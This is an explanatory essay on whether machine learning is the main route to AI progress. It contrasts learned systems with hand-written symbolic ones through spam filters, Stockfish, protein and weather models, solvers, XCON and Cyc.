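# Machine learning as the main route to AI progress, and what a breakthrough without learning would need

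## What machine learning is, and why it is a method and not a use

Machine learning is a way of building computer programs in which an automatic procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers or structure until its results improve. The procedure uses examples supplied by the program's builders, or records of what happens when the program acts, so the builders don't write out how the program should behave. Machine learning is part of artificial intelligence (AI), the broader effort to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as holding a conversation, planning a route or reading an X-ray. Nearly all the AI in the news since 2012 was built with machine learning.

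Machine learning is one method of building AI systems for uses such as translation, medical diagnosis and writing code, though people sometimes list it as a use itself. Programmers once built translation systems from dictionaries and grammar rules instead, and MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, ran on if-then rules that its developers had taken from doctors. Because machine learning is a method, there is no good answer to whether it is the main use of AI. It is meaningful, though harder, to ask whether it is the main route to better AI.

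Machine learning is not the newest method either. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a network of simple neuron-like units that add up numeric inputs. Gary Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* contrasts Rosenblatt with Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who thought that manipulating symbols was the only reasonable way forward. Also in the 1950s, Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote a checkers program that adjusted how it evaluated positions as it played, and he reported in 1959 that such a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. By contrast, the Logic Theorist of 1956, by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, looked for proofs in symbolic logic by applying rules that they had written down.

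The two approaches are about the same age, then, and what has changed is which one leads. For roughly three decades the symbolic approach simply was what people meant by AI, as the software developer Golo Roden recalls in *Is symbolic AI more relevant than ever?* Neural networks overtook it by a wide margin only in the early 2010s, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*

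### One task, done several ways

Spam filtering shows the difference well, because people have done it both ways.

A programmer can write a spam filter by hand, with a rule that moves a message to the spam folder if it contains the word "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. This is symbolic AI, which uses explicit symbols, rules and logic that people can read. Anyone who reads the rules can see why the filter moved a message. But once spammers start writing "pr1ze", the programmer has to notice and add another rule.

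Now suppose nobody writes the rule. Turn each message into two numbers: x₁ is 1 if the word "prize" appears and 0 if it doesn't, and x₂ does the same for "meeting". The filter computes a score

s = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and treats the message as spam when s is above zero. The three weights (the w's) all start at zero. Someone supplies messages already marked as spam or not spam, and each time the filter gets one wrong, a fixed procedure corrects the weights. After a missed spam it adds 1 to w₀ and to the weight of every listed word in the message. After a false alarm it subtracts 1 from the same weights.

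The first message, "Claim your prize", is marked as spam. Its score is 0, so the filter misses it, and w₀ and w₁ both rise to 1. The next message, "Meeting at three", is not spam. Its score is 1, so the filter wrongly flags it, and w₀ falls back to 0 and w₂ drops to −1. After these two corrections, the filter classifies both messages correctly. It also catches "Your prize is waiting", which was not in its training data, with a score of 1. This is essentially Rosenblatt's procedure. A practical filter works the same way but tracks many thousands of words and trains on far more mail. When "pr1ze" turns up, its weight rises as soon as users mark a few messages containing it as spam.

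The other terms fit around this example.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. In the toy filter, a person chose which words to count. A deep network takes in the whole text, and training shapes its early layers to detect whatever patterns help. The later layers combine those patterns. A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system trained on very large amounts of text, usually with further training afterwards to make it useful. A user can ask an LLM whether a message looks like spam, though nobody built it as a spam filter. So LLMs are one kind of deep learning, deep learning is one kind of machine learning, and machine learning is one part of AI.

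Search means systematically trying possible moves, proofs or programs and keeping those that pass a test. It suits chess and logic, where the test is exact. For example, a chess position either is checkmate or it isn't. Spam has no exact test, but a program could still search through millions of short rules for the one that best sorts ten thousand messages already marked as spam or not spam. That would be both search and machine learning, because the rule it chooses depends on the messages.

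A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system joins a trained neural network to explicit rules, search or a checker. For example, a spam filter is a hybrid if a neural network scores each message and a written rule lets through mail from the user's contacts, whatever the score.

### When a program counts as non-learning

Whether AI could advance without learning depends partly on which programs count as not using it. Some are hard to classify, and labeling a program "learning" doesn't settle whether it learns.

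A non-learning system has no part fitted to data or experience, either when it was built or while it runs. A part here is anything in the program that affects its output. It is fitted if an automatic procedure chose it because it did well on a set of examples or trials, and the program now relies on it for cases outside that set. One fitted part is enough to make the program a learning system. The program is non-learning if people wrote each part or the program deduced it from the problem it was given. This is true even if the people learned from data themselves. If a programmer reads a thousand spam messages and then writes ten rules, her program is still non-learning.

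Engineering has clear examples of both learning and non-learning methods. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, note that if the workings of a world are simple and fully known in advance, mathematics alone can yield the best sequence of actions, without learning. Control theory covers such cases. For example, a cruise control designed from a car's known weight and engine power involves no learning. In adaptive control, the controller estimates some of those quantities from how the machine responds, so a cruise control that estimates a truck's load this way counts as learning.

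Then there are the harder ones.

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the whole formula true. When it hits a dead end, it records a new constraint, which specialists call a learned clause. Despite the name, this is not machine learning, because the solver deduces the clause from the formula rather than using past cases to guess about future ones. The solver would count as using machine learning if its developers had used software to tune its settings on a collection of old problems.

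A chess program can use a numerical weight for each piece to evaluate positions. If the programmer decides that a knight is worth three pawns and types in the number, the program is non-learning. If a procedure adjusts the number until the program best predicts the results of recorded games, the program has learned, even though the code looks the same. Stockfish, which Scientific American calls today's best chess program, clearly uses learning, but it is a hybrid because it pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

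**Evolutionary search** makes random changes to a population of candidates, keeps the best and repeats. Whether this involves learning depends on how the candidates are judged. Suppose they are procedures for sorting eight numbers, and the program accepts one only after confirming that it works on every possible ordering. This is search without learning, because the result rests on a complete check. If the candidates are instead controllers for a walking robot, and the program keeps those that fell over least in a hundred trials, the surviving controllers are fitted to those trials and may not cope with a new floor.

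An LLM can adapt within a conversation. If it is shown a few messages marked "spam" and a few marked "fine", it will often sort the next one correctly. Is this learning? When an interviewer raised this kind of adaptation in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial, error and reward), answered, "Their weights never change." Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company called Oak Lab, said that extra text changes the model's state, and that the model has already learned how to use such text in its next prediction, but the weights stay as training left them. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik likewise write that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed.

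Other people do call this in-context learning, and the behaviour is real whatever its name. Either way, an LLM is a learning system because its weights came from data, even if it learns nothing more after release. The dispute matters for a separate question, whether a system keeps learning in use. Javed grants that a few products do, such as the code editor Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and then updates the weights in one batch.

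The test gives only a yes or a no, but how much a program relies on learning is often a matter of degree. A chess program with one tuned number in ten thousand lines of hand-written code counts as a "learning system", which seems a bit unfair. In such cases it is more informative to replace the tuned number with a hand-picked one and see how much worse the program plays.

"Non-learning" and "symbolic" are also different properties, though they are easy to confuse. Marcus separates how a system arises from how it operates. A program that learns rules people can read, as in the search for a spam rule above, is both symbolic and learned. Marcus also points out that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts recognised in 1943 that one could wire neuron-like units together to carry out logic directly. A network wired by hand in that way would be neural and non-learning.

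### Three claims that people run together

"Machine learning is how AI progresses" can mean at least three things. It can mean that learning is the most used method today, which one can check by counting. It can mean that learning has produced most recent progress, which is a claim about history. Or it can mean that learning is the only route to further progress, which is a prediction, and a person can accept the first two claims without accepting the third.

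The third claim is also ambiguous, because it could mean that deep learning is enough or that nothing else would work. Marcus quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, as saying in 2020 that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." If Hinton is right, deep learning is enough, but other methods might work too. Sutton comes closer to the stronger claim. He told Nature, in the feature that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake". But this is hedged advice about where to put one's effort.

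Many researchers doubt the sufficiency claim, at least for neural networks. Scientific American reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone will be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, the vast majority said no, and most thought that a large amount of symbolic AI would be needed. This gives only limited support to non-learning AI, because adding symbolic AI to neural networks would produce hybrids that still learn.

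People get from the second claim to the third mostly by extrapolation. In the essay Marcus was answering, Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that people had predicted the failure of deep learning before and had been wrong. Marcus replied that inductive arguments from history are notoriously weak, and that deep learning had specific trouble with reasoning and with situations unlike its training data. Some of his evidence is now outdated. He cited Minerva, a mathematical model that struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. By October 2026, even LeCun, a severe critic of LLMs, was saying that their approach excels at coding and mathematics, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026).

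So the extrapolation has done better than Marcus expected, but it supports only the forecast that learning will keep working. One method's long run of successes is little evidence about methods that hardly anyone has tried at a comparable scale, and Roden complains that hardly anyone now seriously considers alternatives. The "only route" claim therefore needs a separate argument for why programs without learning must eventually stop improving.

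### Rivals to LLMs that still learn

News stories often report that a famous researcher, most notably LeCun or Sutton, considers LLMs a dead end. Both want a different kind of learning, so if either succeeded, the result would still be an advance in machine learning, even though it would be a defeat for LLMs. A reader could easily mistake their criticism of LLMs for a rejection of machine learning.

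LeCun's alternative is the world model. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines it as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world, so that a machine can plan by comparing the outcomes of different actions. Such a model would train on images, video, audio and other noisy data rather than on huge amounts of text. His company aims to have the model learn abstract representations of its sensor data and make predictions using those representations, ignoring unpredictable details.

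 AMI Labs names industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the fields where it hopes to apply the result.

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods which scale with computing power beat built-in human knowledge. He wants an agent that keeps learning from its own experience after release. In a lecture at MIT, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that the agent's design should contain "nothing specific to the world". The agent would set itself small problems, much as a baby works out how to make a toy repeat a sound, and build its knowledge from the solutions. According to the abstract of an earlier talk, *The Oak Architecture*, every component of the design learns continually. Continual learning is also the current obstacle. Sutton told the MIT audience that conventional deep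 learning can fail catastrophically when it has to keep learning, and that without a reliable fix he had no large-scale example to show them.

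## Where learning has taken over and where it has not

Evidence for the first of the three claims, that learning is the most used method, comes mostly from counts of papers and patents. The sources of progress are harder to count. The best evidence about them comes from fields where a trained system replaced a hand-built one and someone measured the difference.

### Counting papers and patents

According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, machine learning was the most common topic of AI research in 2024, with 37% of all topic labels. A paper can carry several labels, so one on trained image recognition also counts towards computer vision. The report's chart has 195,890 publications under machine learning, which is 76% of the total of about 257,890 AI publications. Knowledge-based systems have 20,590 (8%) and logic and reasoning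 11,500 (4%), and some of those papers will be about learning as well.

Patents give less clear evidence. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, searched US patents from the first eleven months of 2023 for 41 keywords. Of the 65,852 patents they classed as AI, 39,634 (60%) mention machine learning and only 1,049 (under 2%) mention expert systems, which are rule-based programs like MYCIN. But a patent can mention a method without relying on it, and the keyword list has no terms for solvers, planning or search. A patent on a better scheduling solver would be counted only if it also contained a listed word, such as "algorithm". Patents also lag behind the technology, and only 122 of these mention large language models, although they date from the year after ChatGPT came out.

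A broader definition of AI changes the result a great deal. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, describe a US patent office project that uses trained classifiers to label patent documents. For 1976 to 2020, either the old or the new version of the classifiers flagged about 2.63 million documents as AI. Machine learning accounts for 14% of these, while 52% fall under "planning and control", meaning systems that generate plans to reach specified goals. I would not lean on either number, 

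since the two versions disagreed about 70% of the machine-learning documents and 63% of the planning ones. The project's staff also found it hard to tell a planning system from ordinary software that reads a signal and responds to it.

In 2019 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, found machine learning in more than a third of all AI inventions worldwide up to 2016 and called it the dominant technique. Its newest count covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Generative AI accounts for 8.7% of AI patent families (a family is the group of filings for one invention), up from 6.1% in 2023 (WIPO, 2026).

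AI researchers clearly study machine learning more than any other method, and inventors probably mention it most in patents, unless every automatic controller counts as AI. It may not be the most used method, because papers and patents do not measure how often people run a program. A route-finding method, for example, can answer queries for decades without generating a new paper. People also tend to stop calling a method AI once it works reliably, so many older programs that do not learn are left out of the count.

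### Four fields where trained systems won

**Image recognition** changed in 2012. In that year's ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep network, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

The runner-up also used learning. Experts had designed the features it measured, such as the directions of edges in each patch of the picture, but a trained classifier sorted pictures by those features. Deep learning replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones. Some human design remained in AlexNet too. Its layers apply the same small detectors all over the picture because its designers knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame.

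In **translation**, learning replaced hand-written rules before the better-known switch to neural networks, which replaced one learning method with another. In a 2005 Arabic-to-English test run by NIST, the US standards institute, Google's statistical system, which had learned from human translations, scored 0.51. Systran, a system built mainly on hand-written rules, scored 0.11. The scores exaggerate the gap because they use BLEU, which compares a program's wording with that of human translators. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues showed in 2006 that human judges could prefer Systran to a statistical system with a much higher BLEU score. Google still dropped Systran for its own system in 2007. In 2016 it began replacing the statistical system with a neural network, and reported 60% fewer errors on average in human comparisons.

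**Protein structure prediction** means working out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Every two years, the CASP contest tests programs on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in 2020. John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. That method also used neural networks, so AlphaFold 2's margin over purely physical simulation was presumably larger.

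AlphaFold 2 still depended heavily on earlier work. It learned from the public archive of protein structures, which laboratories had spent decades determining by experiment. It also needed conventional search software to find related sequences in other organisms. A hand-built model of the forces between atoms then fixed small physical impossibilities in the final structure, but this made little difference to accuracy.

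**Weather forecasting** is the most interesting of the four, because the old method was good and scientists knew the physics. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their trained model, GraphCast, was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European weather centre, ECMWF, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. ECMWF put its own trained model into regular service alongside the physics model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

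GraphCast beat that physics model at forecasting, but the trained models still need it, or something like it. There is no complete hourly record of atmospheric measurements since 1979, so GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction in which ECMWF used a physics model to fill the gaps between real observations. GraphCast also starts each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that comes from the same kind of process.

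These results support the second claim fairly strongly for the fields concerned. They are a selected sample, because people write about the fields where learning won. In three of the four, at least part of the margin is between a newer learning method and an older one, so the whole margin can't be credited to learning over hand-written knowledge. A cleaner comparison would replace hand-written knowledge with learning and keep the rest of the program the same.

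### Stockfish, where one part changed

The chess program Stockfish comes close to that. To choose a move, it searches possible sequences of moves and replies, and an evaluation scores each position where the search stops. Until 2020, the evaluation was a formula that experts had written from chess concepts such as king safety.

Stockfish 11, the last version with only the hand-written evaluation, was already far stronger than human players. When its developers released it, they estimated that on an ordinary four-core computer it could match the human world champion while using a thousandth of his thinking time. People had chosen what the evaluation formula measured, but the developers had tuned the formula with large numbers of automated test games, so it was not a pure non-learning system by the strict test given earlier.

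In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, which a program had produced by searching each position to a moderate depth. In effect, the network learned to estimate what a search would find without running one. It had to be fast, since the search calls it constantly. A typical move changes only a piece or two, so the program can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest. This made the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

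Both evaluations fed the same search, and the developers played them against each other. With one processor thread per side, the network version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Counting a draw as half a point, it took 63% of the points. Chess players convert such a share, s, into a difference in Elo rating:

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

For s = 0.63 this gives about 93 Elo points. A second match of 40,000 games, with eight threads and more time, gave 89. Stockfish 11 had been 50 points stronger than the version before it, so changing this one part gained nearly twice as much as that whole release. The next full release, Stockfish 12, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. A pair is two games from the same opening, with colours switched. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, put its lead at about 130 points, but that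 includes other improvements.

The hand-written evaluation stayed in Stockfish for three more years. The developers hoped it would give them ideas for the network or the search, but it didn't. By 2023 it was used only in positions where one side was so far ahead in pieces that a quick, rough number was good enough. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note attached to the change that deleted it, says it made up roughly a quarter of the code. Removing it weakened the program by about 2 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. The networks had improved in the meantime, and Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases* page puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind them.

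Stockfish 16.1, the chess engine's first release without handcrafted evaluation, used a second, smaller neural network for easily decided positions. Stockfish 19 dropped the smaller network in 2026 because the main network did better by then.

Learning has not replaced the search, which is a large part of the program. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can examine over 500 million positions a second. People wrote the rules of chess into it and designed the method for deciding which lines to follow. The search now does some learning too, adjusting its evaluations according to patterns it met earlier in the same search. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 more points, with a redesigned network and hundreds of billions of training positions.

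The 93 points measure how much better a learned evaluation is than a hand-written one when both are paired with a fast search, not how much of Stockfish's strength comes from learning. The program could already match the champion in a thousandth of the time, mostly through search and expert knowledge. Chess therefore supports the claim that learning drove recent progress, but it also shows how strong a program can be with very little learning.

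### What still runs mainly without learning

Outside games, whole industries still rely mainly on hand-written methods. In its report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), the main association of AI researchers, writes that solvers and related reasoning systems "play a key role in critical real-world applications". It lists hardware and software verification, the safety of communications protocols, planning and resource allocation. These main examples are sound, although the researchers who led the chapter work on such methods and so have some stake in the claim, and their list of systems includes probabilistic models that people often fit to data.

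Chip verification is one example. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Testing can't rule out such an error, because two 64-bit numbers can form 2¹²⁸ pairs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A proof can cover every pair at once. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that formal verification had replaced testing as the main way of checking the design of the part of the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic.

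Software companies use the same family of tools. Customers of Amazon's cloud service write policies that determine who may open which files, and they can easily expose something by mistake. Amazon translates the policies into logical formulas and uses solvers to check whether any outsider could get in. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company was running a billion such queries a day. Patent and paper counts leave out this kind of use.

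In scheduling and logistics, cutting costs matters more than proof. The delivery company UPS built a system called ORION that decides the order of a driver's daily stops. In the mid-2010s, UPS expected it to save about 100 million miles of driving a year. General-purpose solvers for such problems are still improving, and MiniZinc (2026) runs a yearly contest for them. The organisers class 13 of the 20 problems in 2026 as real-world, including workforce allocation and a warehouse problem. Google's free solver, OR-Tools CP-SAT, won four of the five categories. The contest shows that people are still developing these solvers and testing them on practical problems, though it doesn't show how many companies use them.

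Route finding is probably the example most readers use. The basic method for finding the shortest path through a network goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1959. Later refinements process the road map in advance, so a computer can find the best route across a continent in about a thousandth of a second. The route is exactly the best one, given the travel time for each stretch of road. But nobody can write a rule for how slow a certain bridge will be on Friday at five, and Google has used neural networks to predict travel times since at least 2020. A modern route planner thus resembles Stockfish, with learned numbers going into a hand-written search.

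### What these tasks have in common

The usual explanation is that such tasks have exact rules and checkable answers, and that mistakes have serious consequences. I think this is roughly right, but the three conditions matter for different reasons.

A program can solve a problem by deduction only if someone has stated the problem completely, in exact rules, and following those rules to the end doesn't take too much computation. An engineer can define what a multiplier circuit should do for every input, but nobody has managed to do that for "this is a photograph of a cat". The laws governing air and atoms are well known, but trained systems still did better in weather and protein prediction because following those laws in full detail takes far too much computation.

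A checkable answer can mean two things. Anyone can check that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. It is much harder to check that no better timetable exists, or that a chip has no input on which it fails, because these are statements about every possible case. A solver that finishes its work can establish them. A trained network by itself gives an answer without that assurance, even if the answer is usually right. (Trained models can now write proofs as well, but a checker without learning still decides whether a proof is valid.)

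Whether the assurance of an exact method is worth having depends on how much harm an error would do. It is clearly worth having for a processor that will go into millions of computers, but it hardly matters for a drive across town, where a route two minutes longer than the best would do no harm. Route planners still use exact search because it is already so fast that a learned substitute would save very little time.

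The chess program Stockfish combines learned and unlearned methods. The rules for moving pieces are exact, so its search applies them as written. In most positions nobody can calculate who is winning, so Stockfish relies on a neural network's learned estimate. Once seven or fewer pieces remain, it can use tables of exact results instead of the network's estimate. Programmers computed these tables by working backwards from every possible final position.

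## Why hand-written knowledge fell behind

The rules of chess fit on a page, so typing them into a program takes little work. Most human knowledge takes far more space, and somebody has to write down every piece that a hand-written program will use. In 1950, before the field of AI had a name, Alan Turing estimated how much work this would take.

### Turing's estimate

Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He said he would be surprised if it needed more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage, which is 125 megabytes and half of what he gave as the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He himself was producing about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that pace, every day for fifty years, would write

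60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

That is 3,000 years of daily work, and Turing noted that it would be enough only "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little mechanism that people could easily program something similar, and he assumed that teaching it would take about as much work as bringing up a human child. He had already tried teaching a simple machine with rewards and punishments, though he didn't consider the experiment a real success. A reward carries very little information, so he thought the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. He even considered building a complete system of logic into the child machine. He objected to typing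 in everything an adult knows, but not to using symbols.

The figure of 10⁹ was a guess, and nobody knows how much hand-written program would be enough. But the argument doesn't depend much on the figure, because if people write the knowledge, the labour grows at least in proportion to the knowledge.

### An expert system that paid for itself

Developers of expert systems, the rule-based programs that dominated commercial AI in the 1980s, kept the labour down by picking narrow subjects. An expert system contains facts about the current case and a set of if-then rules. A general program called an inference engine looks for a rule whose conditions match the facts and carries out its "then" part. This changes the facts, so another rule may match, and the engine repeats the process until it has an answer.

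One of the most successful was R1, later renamed XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the computer maker DEC. A customer's order for one of DEC's VAX computers came to about 90 components and often left out something the machine needed to work. R1 added the missing parts and drew diagrams showing the technician where everything went. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) describes the program as having 772 rules and a database of 420 components. One rule was roughly that if R1 was assigning devices to controllers, a two-port disk drive was still unassigned, and two controllers of the right type were free, it should connect the drive to both.

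McDermott began with five or six days of tuition and two manuals, from which he wrote fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers. These handled the simplest orders. He then spent four months showing R1's output to experts. When an expert objected to something, McDermott found the rule responsible and either changed it or split it into two rules for different situations. The number of rules about VAX computers nearly tripled. In a formal test on 50 orders in late 1979, six experts traced the remaining mistakes to 12 pieces of faulty knowledge, and after corrections R1 got all the affected orders right.

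Hand-written knowledge could be well worth its cost. XCON did a job that DEC had already tried and failed to do with a conventional program. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

XCON was hard to keep up to date. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years the system had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 60 rule changes a week. XCON still performed well, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC designed a new programming language largely to cope with this. Wright (1993) calls upkeep the most serious drawback of the approach.

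Part of the difficulty is that rules affect one another. In the 1980 version, an average of three different rules could fire directly after any given rule, so a change to one could alter what the others did. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of rules, from about 300,000 pairs among 772 rules to about 19 million among 6,200. Somebody has to know which pairs interact, even though most never do.

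Expert systems also had trouble with exceptions, because they contained no knowledge outside their subject and couldn't detect when a case didn't belong to it. In the standard joke, a medical program is given a description of reddish spots on a rusty car and diagnoses measles. A programmer can add a rule that cars don't catch measles, but there is no end to such rules, and no doctor would think to mention them in an interview.

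An expert system can improve only as fast as people can work out what they know, state it exactly, and fix the existing rules that the new ones break. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University, who led much of the early work on expert systems, called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

### Cyc

Doug Lenat tried to solve this by writing down the missing common sense once, for every program to share. He started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas and later ran it through his own company, Cycorp. In the 1970s he had written a program that started from 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to try. He came to believe that a program with little knowledge would always stop making discoveries. He planned to enter knowledge by hand for about a decade, until Cyc had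 enough to learn the rest by reading, and eventually by doing experiments.

Nobody bothers to print this kind of knowledge. Lenat (1995) gives as examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter while half a table is not a table. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found such facts. They took random pieces of text and asked what the writer had assumed. To understand "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff then looked for the most general version of the fact that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads", and wrote it in CycL, Cyc's logical language.

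Cyc's staff used general rules to avoid entering every fact separately. Telling Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and so on for every pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. The staff instead loaded the biologists' classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one falls under the other.

Lenat and Marcus also work through an inference. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc's rules for this, in English, are:

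1. People love their children.
2. If you find out that someone you love has achieved something significant, you are happy.
3. If something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking a first step is a significant achievement.
5. If you see an event, you know who did it and what they did.
6. A daughter is one of a person's children.

The program starts by assuming the opposite, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. Rules 6 and 1 imply that people love their daughters, so this person loves this daughter. Rule 5 implies that the person knows she has taken the step, and rule 4 says the step is a significant achievement. It follows from rule 2 that the person is happy, and from rule 3 that they are smiling, which contradicts the assumption. Cyc therefore answers yes, with this chain of steps as its explanation.

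The logic is sound, but most of the rules are only usually true. If each of the six held 95% of the time, independently of the others, the conclusion would be safe about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. At 99% per step, such an argument would hold only 37% of the time. This figure understates Cyc's reliability, since some steps are true by definition and the program also weighs arguments against a conclusion. Still, it shows why exceptions are a much bigger problem for common sense than for mathematics. In the 2025 *Nature* feature that Scientific American reprinted, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling made a similar complaint, saying that turning common sense into maths is "almost surely a bad idea" and pointing out that not everyone loves their children.

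Speed was another difficulty. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general theorem prover working directly on CycL was far too slow, so the staff wrote special-purpose reasoners for common kinds of question. One of them stores every chain of locations in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 such reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, so people were writing the reasoning by hand as well as the facts.

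Cyc grew to more than 25 million axioms (the rules and facts it takes as given). Yuxi Liu, in the obituary *Cyc*, estimates that it took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about $8 and ten minutes of work per axiom, including all the software. The total labour was close to Turing's figure of 3,000 years, although Cyc never came near to passing for a person.

Cyc did find uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was meant to show the reasoning behind each match. Cyc also inspired other projects, including Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of more than 500 billion facts. But Cyc never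 took over its own education, which was the most important step in Lenat's plan. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc after forty years.

#### Was the test fair?

The best evidence that Cyc's problem wasn't simply a lack of money comes from Lenat himself. He and Marcus write that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting got longer. Cyc's defenders can argue that it was underfunded, since $200 million over forty years is $5 million a year, which is tiny by the standards of today's AI companies. But more money would have bought more people, which hadn't helped. It might also have bought better tools. Trained models that can draft rules may now be such a tool, but nothing of the kind existed for most of Cyc's life.

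A better defence is that Cyc was closed. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which still argues for reasoning from common sense, suggests this as a possible reason for the lukewarm response outside Cycorp. The company released a free version, but it consisted mostly of classifications, without much of the knowledge that made Cyc distinctive. Outside researchers therefore had little chance to improve the system or find its flaws.

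Neural networks got better on public tests as computers got faster, so people could see the approach working before it became dominant. Cyc has no comparable record of scores that rose as its developers added axioms. This weakens the argument that critics judged Cyc too early, though the argument deserves some weight, because neural networks also looked like a failure for decades and anyone who dismissed them in 1990 was wrong. One closed project can't show that hand-written common sense is impossible, but Cyc is by far the largest attempt, and it gives little reason to expect that another 25 million axioms would be enough.

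### How training avoids the bottleneck

McDermott's four months with the experts were a lot like training a model. R1 gave an answer, someone pointed out an error, and McDermott worked out which rule had caused it and how to change that rule. A training algorithm does those last two steps automatically.

In the spam filter described earlier, this was easy, because each weight belonged to one word. In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the output only through all the layers after it. The builders therefore define a loss, L, a number that gets larger as the output gets worse. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus, and finds how much L would change if each weight rose slightly. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

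wᵢ ← wᵢ − η × ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Finding all these corrections takes only about twice as much arithmetic as producing the output, however many weights there are. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run for each, which is impractical for a network with billions of them.

LLMs don't need an expert to point out the errors either, at least in the first and largest stage of training. The model is trained to predict the next word in ordinary text, and the text itself contains the answer. If the model is given the words before "wet" in the sentence about the horse and assigns "wet" a probability of 1%, the loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. At 10% it would be 2.3. The correction adjusts every weight slightly so that "wet" becomes a bit more likely in that context. One sentence changes the model almost not at all. But over millions of sentences,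 a model predicts better if its weights somehow reflect that horses have heads and barns have roofs, so training pushes the weights toward reflecting such facts, which Cycorp paid people to write down.

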